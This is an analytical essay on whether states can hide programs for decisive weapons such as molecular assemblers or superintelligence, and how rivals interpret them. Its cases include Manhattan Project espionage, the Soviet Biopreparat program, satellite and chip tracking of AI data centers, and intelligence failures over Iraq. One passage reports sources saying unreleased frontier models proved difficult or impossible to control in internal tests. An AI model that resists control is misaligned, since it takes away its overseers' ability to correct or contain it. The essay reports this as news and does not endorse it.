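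Gubrud's doubts concern how states would use assemblers, while the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley doubted that anyone could make them. He argued in 2001 that a machine placing atoms one at a time would not have room for all the tiny manipulators needed to control the atoms around the reaction, and that the atoms would stick to the manipulators. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such manipulators, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make most of the materials engineers want. Drexler maintained that mechanical positioning could work without water, and the two did not resolve the dispute.

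Even supporters of the technology came to see the runaway replicator as a lesser concern. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cite an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which said that to spread through the environment a replicator would have to move, protect itself, carry its own instructions, digest whatever it found and build copies, all in one tiny package. The center saw almost no military value in such a replicator and no risk that anyone would make one by accident. Drexler also wrote in 2004 that productive nanotechnology would not require autonomous self-replicating machines. It could use factories full of fixed equipment that would do nothing outside the factory. He thought weapons were a greater concern, because they would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more investment.

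This retreat affects the accident scenario more than the strategic one. If factories can build more factories, their number can still double repeatedly, and a state could fill its arsenal without releasing self-copying machines into the wild. But factories would probably need more sites, power and raw material than a vat of microscopic machines, and if doubling took weeks, the follower would have time to respond. In his later work, Drexler replaced the term "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing", a change that a reviewer on Fourmilab calls a "fundamental reset" of his original vision.

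In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) reported that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible, but considered it worth taking seriously, partly because researchers could already move single atoms with scanning microscopes and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry had gone to work on molecular machines. Part of the 2024 prize went to the design of new proteins, which Drexler had proposed as a starting point. As of 2026, no general-purpose assembler exists. Neither scanning microscopes nor folded DNA can manufacture large objects under program control, which is the shortcoming GiveWell describes.

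Umbrello and Baum also think the fear of an arms race may be overstated. Of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. That history is reassuring about most states, but Drexler was worried about the two that did race.

### Superintelligence against nuclear deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could be decisive even against a nuclear-armed enemy. He imagined sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and robotic factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise warn that sole control of superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence.

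Fearon disagrees. He objects that no policy can be shown to help if AI can be assumed to have any power the laws of physics allow. He looks instead for things that even a superintelligence would struggle to do. It could not predict which of several plans a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. It also could not estimate with much confidence how a huge operation would go if no one had tried anything like it.

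To disarm a rival in a first strike, the builder would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned without a full rehearsal. The rival could make this harder by using decoys and by moving its missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not follow. The analyst Edward Geist, on whose work Fearon draws, argues that combining the sensor data needed to find every target may be computationally intractable for any machine.

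A cyberattack that disabled a rival's nuclear command system might avoid the need to find every weapon. Fearon answers that nuclear forces already keep much of their command equipment off outside networks and could isolate it further. The disruption would also be temporary, so the builder would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

He expects missile defense to be harder still. The rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys and launch more than the defense could track. It could also attack without missiles. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. A state sure that its missiles would fail might hide small bombs in the enemy's cities, perhaps bringing them in along drug-smuggling routes.

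Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They doubt that AI will soon make submarines or mobile missiles easy enough to find, or missile defense reliable enough, for a state to attack a major nuclear power with confidence.

These arguments are strong against the claim that a superintelligence would automatically make its owner safe from retaliation, but they depend on the rival having time to adapt. Air gaps, decoys and new submarine bases take years, and Fearon accepts that the speed of such measures would depend on politics and organization. He replies that the builder would be slow too, because it would have to turn even a brilliant weapon design into factories, trained units and working procedures. That is true of today's arms industry, but less so if machines do most of the manufacturing, as Drexler and Gubrud expected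 from advanced AI combined with assemblers.

A second difficulty is that several of the rival's countermeasures are themselves dangerous. Missiles that need no contact with headquarters after launch are harder to disable but also harder to recall. Bombs hidden abroad would alarm any government that learned of them. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could bring greater risks as well as costs. A builder that never came close to a decisive advantage could still lead its rival to keep its forces closer to hair-trigger alert.

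Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he regards such powers as fanciful. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists manipulating an adversary's political system among the capabilities that enthusiasts have claimed for advanced AI, along with irresistible attack, invulnerability to attack and explosive economic growth. Of these, only growth seems likely without a major technical surprise, and growth alone would not let the builder invade a nuclear-armed state.

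### What the rival believes

Fearon's argument depends heavily on the impossibility of testing a disarming strike. Without a test, the builder could never be confident that a strike would succeed, which gives it a good reason not to try one. But the rival cannot run the test either, so it cannot be confident that the strike would fail, and that uncertainty can frighten it.

Whether a rival attacks depends on its own estimate of the technology. An impossible weapon can raise *t*, the probability in the worked example, as much as a real one if the rival's leaders think it might work. Mueller similarly writes that the pace of AI progress matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe and expect. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, worries that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent.

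Cold War governments were hard to convince that their deterrents were safe. The technical basis for a durable nuclear balance was in place by the early to middle 1960s, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union firmly concluded that the balance would last, and both kept looking for ways to escape it. At Reykjavík, Gorbachev was alarmed by Reagan's missile shield even though no one had built it.

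A mistaken belief would still have to be strong to cause a war, because an open attack on the program would risk immediate nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely for similar reasons and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

Drexler's scenario can therefore still occur even if assemblers prove impossible, provided that this is discovered too late or the rival does not believe it. The scientists best able to judge that a secret weapon will never work are usually the ones building it, and the rival would put little trust in what they say.

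## Whether a large research program can be kept secret

Drexler's first premise is that an all-out effort would involve too many people for too many years to stay hidden. But a builder may want to hide four things: that the program exists, how large it is, how far it has progressed, and what it is for.

The existence and size of a large program are usually hard to hide. Construction crews arrive, specialists leave their universities, and suppliers notice unusual orders. The program's progress and purpose are easier to hide, because thousands of people can build and even run a plant without learning what it produces or what the product is for.

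Rough arithmetic supports Drexler. Suppose each person in a program has one chance in 100,000 per year of telling the rival something useful, and the program takes 300,000 person-years, about the scale of the Manhattan Project. The rival could then expect three leaks, and the chance of no leak would be about 5 percent. If only 500 people know the program's purpose and work on it for three years, the chance of a leak is 1.5 percent. The weakest assumption here is that everyone is equally unlikely to talk.

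### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building or running plants. The Army built towns for them. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, grew to about 75,000 residents. Workers at Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

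General Leslie Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments and told people only what they needed for their own jobs. At Oak Ridge, young women with no scientific training adjusted the dials on machines that separated uranium isotopes, without knowing that the machines contained uranium. The government's Office of Censorship asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, and nearly all of them complied.

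Many people still noticed signs of the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about an enormous plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. A month later Truman wrote to a former colleague that the plant would produce a terrific explosion for a secret weapon. He got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper columnist, back from a vacation in New Mexico, described a "forbidden city" at Los Alamos and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also repeated local rumors about explosives and about a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

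Germany, the enemy the Manhattan Project was meant to beat, never learned enough about it to act. It had few agents in the United States and no way to photograph Tennessee from the air. When German physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima, some of them at first refused to believe it. One of the largest research programs in history, run by a democracy, stayed hidden for three years from the rival with the most reason to look for it, which counts against Drexler's premise.

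The Soviet Union did much better, beginning in Britain. John Cairncross worked for Lord Hankey, a British minister with access to the atomic research. According to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, Cairncross began supplying secret documents after Moscow sent out a questionnaire on the subject in the summer of 1941, and Britain long remained a richer source than the United States.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British project, moved to the United States in late 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944. That October, Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who had just turned 19, volunteered information to the Soviets. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and said that a test was due the next month. Between them, the spies gave Moscow a good idea of the program's existence, size, progress and purpose.

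Fuchs and Hall acted from political conviction, and they would have been just as dangerous in a project of a few hundred people. At least four Soviet sources worked at Los Alamos, out of several thousand staff over about two years, or roughly one for every 2,000 person-years. At that rate, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of the 500 people who know a program's purpose would reveal it within three years. Secrecy may depend less on how many people a builder employs than on whether its rival has sympathizers among the scientists.

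### A clue in the journals

Georgy Flyorov inferred, without help from spies, that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. By 1942 he was a Red Army officer. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that when he got hold of some recent foreign journals, he found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. He concluded that the scientists' results had been classified, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb.

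The disappearance of fission papers was informative because physicists had been publishing so many. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged military use of atomic energy on the basis of numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad. By then, American physicists had agreed to withhold new results. Unlike a construction worker at Oak Ridge, who could see that the project was large but not what it was for, Flyorov could infer from the gap that a program existed and what its purpose was. He could not tell how large it was or how soon it would succeed.

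A builder could avoid leaving this kind of clue by letting its scientists keep publishing harmless papers. The risk of leaving one would also be lower in a field where secrecy was already normal.

### What Stalin did with the information

Stalin used what he learned to build his own bomb. In September 1942 his government ordered atomic research to resume, and early the next year it put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of a small laboratory. Flyorov came back from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, but the work stayed small until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

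At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed so little interest that some of the Americans and British present thought he had not understood, but Soviet spies had already told him about the atomic bomb project. A country that wrongly believes its rival is unaware of its program will see no need to reassure that rival.

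Stalin did not attack the United States or threaten to, but his restraint is weak evidence that discovery is harmless. For most of the period the two countries were allies against Germany, and the Soviet Union depended on American supplies. It also had no bombers capable of a serious attack on Oak Ridge or Hanford. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* adds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, considered atomic bombs relatively unimportant in a full-scale war. A rival that can attack the production sites and thinks the weapon will be decisive might behave differently.

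The case also shows that a rival can use leaks to catch up. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely followed the design that Fuchs had described, which probably saved its builders a year or two. Stolen designs shortened the lead the United States could expect, and a rival has less reason to fight over a short-lived disadvantage. The spies in the Manhattan Project supplied enough information both to frighten the Soviet Union and to help it catch up, whereas Drexler's paragraph assumes that a rival will learn only enough to be frightened.

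### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union's own biological weapons program is the hardest to reconcile with Drexler's premise. In 1972 the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. The next year its leaders decided to expand the program, and they soon created Biopreparat to carry out much of the work. Biopreparat was officially part of the civilian microbiology industry. Its institutes made vaccines and other medical products, but they also developed weapons from the agents of plague, anthrax and smallpox.

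Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later said that the whole program, including military laboratories and reserve production plants, employed about 60,000 people at its height. That is nearly half the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project. The program had been running for about 16 years before Western governments learned its true scale.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following year, American officials publicly raised the possibility of a weapons accident. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some eminent Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Foreign governments therefore suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, but they could not establish what the compound was for, let alone how many other sites belonged to the program.

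In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described an organization far larger than Western analysts had imagined. When American and British inspectors visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied the program. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it in 1992, the year Alibek moved to the United States. An American-led team later mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the release and found nearly all in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

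Biopreparat could hide the size of its weapons program because its plants could pass as civilian. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much the same fermenters, freeze-dryers and cold rooms, so an analyst with good photographs could count the buildings but not tell which ones were used for weapons. The state also controlled the press and foreign travel, and most employees knew only a cover story. Many of the 60,000 people who worked there must have known something valuable to a foreign government, but very few ever had a safe chance to pass it on.

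A democracy would probably find it harder to keep such a program secret. Drexler was writing about democracies, so the Soviet case does not directly contradict him. But he expected assemblers to develop from biochemistry, and a laboratory that designs proteins for medicine looks much like one that designs them for molecular machines. Soviet officials suspected the United States of hiding a biological weapons program too.

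### Chips, power and concrete

AI now raises Drexler's question most urgently. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman endorse his premise for AI. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence would risk war unless its rivals didn't grasp the technology's importance, thought they could win the race themselves, or didn't know about the project. They consider secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required".

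AI data centers can be large projects. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of one site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, at $32 billion. The site will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields, and a few thousand construction workers will take about two years to build it.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the largest of these sites using satellite images and permits. Cooling equipment is especially useful to its researchers because modern AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment has to extend outside the building, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the site uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*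 recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies say about their own construction.

Small data centers are harder to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how the outward signs fade as a data center shrinks. They measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider can see |
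|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one cited test, an automated classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. This is a single test on a small sample, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better.

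An agency could also track the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough, high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Data centers also need many other specialized parts, and Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest other places to look, including suppliers' records, infrared images and social media posts.

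Most of these estimates assume that no one is trying to hide the site. A government trying to hide one could build underground, or put the chips in a steelworks that already used as much power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power 100,000 H100s without using the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can be fully confident that there are no hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

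Buyers can get chips in bulk from smugglers despite export controls. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee says that journalists at *The Information* interviewed members of eight networks that were moving H100s into China, and that each network offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At about $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 H100s, few enough to escape notice from above if they all went into one building. When some smugglers learned that inspectors were coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

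The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most detailed estimates of how well a covert AI project could hide. The group has proposed that the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centers. It estimates that China could prepare for a year and then divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage a reader quotes under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. That is roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of 20.2 million chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected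 and moving fast enough to win.

These are judgments rather than measurements, and members of the group disagreed about them. They also assume that both governments enforce the agreement competently. In Drexler's scenario, the rival has no inspectors inside the builder's laboratories, so the builder could hide more. But a project that runs on 1 percent of the world's chips is hardly an all-out effort. With today's methods, a state has to keep its AI program small to keep it secret, and a small program would probably lose to anyone building in the open. Drexler's premise about secrecy therefore holds up well for AI in 2026.

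### Algorithms and unreleased models

It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The data centers on Epoch AI's list look the same from orbit whether they are running experiments, training new models or serving customers. A government could take over part of a commercial data center for a military program without adding any cooling fans to the roof. Biopreparat's ostensibly civilian institutes hid Soviet biological weapons work in a similar way.

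Better algorithms leave even less for a satellite to photograph. An improvement in training might fit on a few pages, and it reduces the number of chips needed for a given result. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data center of a given size therefore becomes more dangerous over time, and that inspectors have to be able to find smaller and smaller ones. A rival that judged a program by its buildings could conclude that it had stalled when it was speeding up.

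The leading companies already publish little about how they train their best models, so if a government classified the work, it would leave no sudden gap in the literature like the one Flyorov noticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mostly proposes watching people instead. Its measures include anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and those close to them, lie detectors, and sting operations to catch scientists willing to join a covert project.

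People do talk about confidential work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

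Drexler would have expected a leak like this from organizations with so many employees. The article also described rapid advances in reasoning about mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, so a foreign analyst who read it would learn where the hidden models had improved, but not by how much. A few public results are more precise. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude in presenting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An analyst can infer from such a result the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum.

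The companies also volunteer some information. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an exploratory system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release the model and described the improvement over its previous best as noticeable, but smaller than the jump earlier in the year. A foreign government that believed this could find it reassuring. A state-run program would presumably stop publishing such reports, and the sudden silence could be a clue that the program existed.

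Heavy use of AI inside the companies may make leaks rarer. If software does most of the research, fewer people need to know how far it has got, and the number of people involved, which had supported Drexler's argument, starts to favor the builder. The data centers would still be conspicuous, so the rival could know a great deal about the program's size and almost nothing about its progress. However, a trained model is a file, and a spy who copied it could measure its abilities directly.

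### Technologies that need little material

Drexler's premise holds best for a technology that needs large plants, scarce components or a lot of electricity throughout its development, as nuclear weapons did in the 1940s and the most advanced AI does today. It holds poorly for biological weapons, which a state can develop with equipment it already has good reasons to own.

An assembler program would probably be hard to hide at first and easier to hide later. The early research might occupy thousands of chemists, protein designers and programmers for many years, and a government that moved them all into secret work would probably reveal the program by doing so. Once a single self-copying assembler existed, the builder would need far fewer people, along with instructions, energy and raw material, and very little of those at first. At the 15-minute copying time that Gubrud suggested, the machines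 could multiply into an arsenal in about a day, leaving a rival hardly any time to notice.

Slower machines would be easier to detect, because the factories they needed would show up in satellite images. The rival would therefore get the least warning if the machines were fast, which is when a short lead would matter most.

This complicates Drexler's reasoning, which relies on both a program too big to hide and a weapon so fast that a day's lead could be fatal. Leaks and satellite images might reveal the years of research, but probably not the final build-up in time for a rival to act. A rival that meant to stop the program by force would therefore have to attack during the research, when it could see a great effort under way but could not tell whether success was one year away or thirty.

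## How a rival's intelligence analysts read a secret program

A rival that learns of a large secret program must still work out its purpose. Drexler expected Soviet analysts to conclude that the democracies were seeking a subtle but decisive weapon. Analysts have jumped to similar conclusions before, sometimes about weapons that did not exist. But many other secret programs did not alarm them, and they missed a few that should have.

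### Capabilities and intentions

Military analysts usually give more weight to what another state could do than to what it intends to do, because a missile force takes years to build and leaves traces, while a government can change its mind quickly or lose the next election. A defense against a new weapon may take a decade to develop, so planners who wait for signs of hostile intent will start too late.

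Planners also have more to fear from failing to prepare for a real decisive weapon than from preparing for an imaginary one. If the first mistake would do 20 times as much harm as the second, it makes sense to prepare whenever the chance that the weapon is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. An agency can plan as if the weapon is real without believing that it is, but its leaders may mistake this planning assumption for an intelligence estimate. That threshold for preparing doesn't justify an attack, since attacking a nuclear-armed state over an imaginary weapon would do far more harm than preparing for one.

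In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asked whether a state can tell a neighbor's offensive forces from its defensive ones. If so, a peaceful neighbor can give some evidence of its intentions by buying fortifications and short-range weapons. Otherwise, peaceful states and aggressors will buy much the same things. Jervis called the situation "doubly dangerous" when the two kinds of forces are hard to tell apart and attacking is easier than defending.

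Research toward assemblers or superintelligence could easily create that situation, because the same laboratory might be working toward a medicine, a shield or a weapon. Until it succeeds, there is no finished device to classify, so the analyst has to judge the program by who pays for it, who runs it, and whether its scientists may publish.

### A worked estimate

As an illustration, suppose an analyst learns of a large foreign research program and thinks that 10 percent of such programs seek a decisive weapon. Out of 1,000 such programs, 100 would seek one and 900 would be harmless.

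Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent estimate that a rival's program seeks a decisive weapon. Suppose also that governments keep 90 percent of decisive-weapon programs secret, but only 30 percent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 such programs, 90 of the 100 that seek a decisive weapon would be secret, as would 270 of the 900 harmless ones. If the analyst learns that the rival's program is secret, the estimate should rise to 25 percent, because 90 of the 360 secret programs seek a decisive weapon.

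Now suppose that the armed forces run 80 percent of the decisive-weapon programs and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Counting only the military-run programs leaves 72 decisive-weapon programs and 54 harmless ones, so the estimated chance of a decisive weapon rises to 57 percent. The analyst, who had thought such a weapon unlikely, now thinks it probable without having seen any sign of the weapon itself.

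The calculation assumes that the clues are independent among harmless programs and among dangerous ones. For example, harmless military programs must be no more secret than harmless civilian ones. But armed forces classify much of their routine work. If harmless military programs are as secret as dangerous ones, an analyst who already knows that the military is in charge learns nothing from the secrecy. Military control alone would raise the estimate to only 31 percent.

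| Starting belief that the program seeks a decisive weapon | Estimate if both clues count | Estimate if secrecy adds nothing to military control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 57% | 31% |
| 30% | 84% | 63% |

What analysts believe at the start matters at least as much as the clues. French analysts considering a secret British laboratory would presumably start near the top row, while Soviet analysts considering an American one in the early 1980s may have started near the bottom.

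Even an estimate of 57 percent wouldn't necessarily take the rival past the 44 percent threshold for war in the earlier example, because that threshold is for the combined chance that the program also succeeds and the builder uses the result against the rival. To reach it, the rival would have to be about 78 percent sure that both would happen.

The objection about routine secrecy seriously weakens Drexler's premise. The United States had many classified military programs in 1986, including an undeclared force of stealth aircraft, and Soviet analysts did not treat each of them as a bid for mastery. An all-out effort is harder to explain away, however, because few harmless programs take up so much of a country's money and talent. If programs seeking a decisive weapon were five times as likely as harmless ones to be that large, the 31 percent estimate would rise to 69 percent. Drexler's premise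 is therefore more convincing if it rests on the program's scale than on its secrecy.

An analyst can also take the absence of any trace of a weapon as proof of skillful concealment. Finding no trace should make the weapon seem less likely to exist, but no evidence could correct an analyst who reasons this way.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program. The United States then destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and began converting the facilities to other uses. Despite this very public renunciation, many Soviet officials apparently did not believe the program had ended.

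In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation through former American weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with scientists who had worked in secret Soviet weapons laboratories. All of them had attended briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Soviet officials who believed the American program had continued thought it had moved into universities and private companies.

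Anyone who accepted that explanation would not have been reassured by a tour of an empty military laboratory. The Soviet Union soon did much the same with Biopreparat, so its officials may have found it natural to suspect the Americans of it. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet intelligence agencies never found any such American effort between 1971 and 1992. Two decades of failed searching should have made them think one was much less likely to exist.

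American deception caused some of the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the government stopped the deception by the middle of the year.

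Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered. A 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that the false stories influenced Soviet leaders, who seem at least to have increased production of an anthrax weapon, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. Both findings could be true if some leaders believed the stories but had other reasons to expand the program.

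Some people certainly had other reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, where the Soviet Union was far behind. Zilinskas repeats a remark credited to Ovchinnikov that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the biological weapons program, had colleagues who thought it achieved little and was unnecessary given nuclear weapons. A secret American program would have given both men a useful argument.

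Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence had access to raw reports showing that the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed them on. Military intelligence often gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures on American capabilities, which helped secure funding for new weapons. The records of the Soviet leaders' decision remain classified, so no one can say how many of them sincerely feared an American program and how many found it useful to claim they did. In either case, they responded by building their own weapons rather than attacking the United States.

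### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the war scare of 1983

Soviet officials could not agree on what the Strategic Defense Initiative meant, even though it was far easier to study than a secret laboratory. Reagan announced it on television in March 1983, and Congress and American physicists argued about it in public for years.

Within days of the United States announcing its missile-defense program, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Some military officials worried that weapons in orbit might also hit targets on the ground. A group of scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov was calmer, arguing that no shield could protect the whole country and that the Soviet Union could defeat one cheaply by using decoys, adding warheads and attacking the satellites. Soviet weapons designers used the American program to win approval in 1985 for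 their own large package of missile-defense and anti-satellite projects.

The calmer view gained influence. Four months after the Reykjavík summit failed, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the shield as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Velikhov's group had been able to read what American critics published about the shield's weaknesses. If the United States had run the program in secret, the scientists would have had much less evidence to use against Andropov's interpretation.

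Soviet fear of a first strike predated the shield. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced Operation RYaN, an acronym of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to report possible signs of preparations for war, such as lights burning late in government offices or an unusual campaign for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They still sent in the alarming observations Moscow had asked for, and Moscow took these as confirmation.

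The KGB also kept a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which oversees American intelligence, described how it worked. The model fixed American strength at 100, and its operators considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and one of 40 dangerously inferior. By 1984 the Soviet score was about 45. Soviet intelligence was therefore watching for both an imminent American strike and the kind of long-term Soviet decline that motivates a preventive attack.

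In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence estimate concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed in 1990, concluding that the United States might inadvertently have placed its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

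Historians still disagree about whether the danger was real. Nate Jones, who helped make the advisory board's report public, thinks it was. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from the former Warsaw Pact, that RYaN was barely working in 1983 and that Soviet intelligence understood that Able Archer was an exercise. There is fairly good evidence that parts of the KGB and the armed forces were seriously afraid, but little evidence that the leadership came close to ordering an attack.

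### Iraq before 2003

A mistaken reading of Iraq's weapons programs led to war in 2003. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found a much larger nuclear program than American analysts had estimated, and the analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it kept such poor records that it could not later prove it. Inspectors left in 1998 and did not return for four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded in March 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991.

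Saddam Hussein let inspectors in and denied having weapons of mass destruction, but he also wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, to think he might still have them. In captivity, he told his FBI interrogator that he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran than about how the United States would respond. He could not easily keep Iran guessing while convincing the United States that the weapons were gone.

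The analysts also had trouble with equipment that had more than one use. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for artillery rockets. A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have active weapons programs, and had explained away the lack of direct evidence as Iraqi deception.

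Some of their clues were much less independent than they looked. Most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. If ten reports from separate sources each double the odds that a weapon exists, together they multiply the odds by about a thousand, but ten reports from the same man should only double them.

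Jervis, who studied the Iraq intelligence failure for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts' central conclusion, that Saddam had not disarmed, was wrong but plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, and he had obstructed inspectors at great cost to his country. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to conclude that he had disarmed. If Jervis is right, a rival might badly misread a secret program even if its analysts were honest and reasonably careful.

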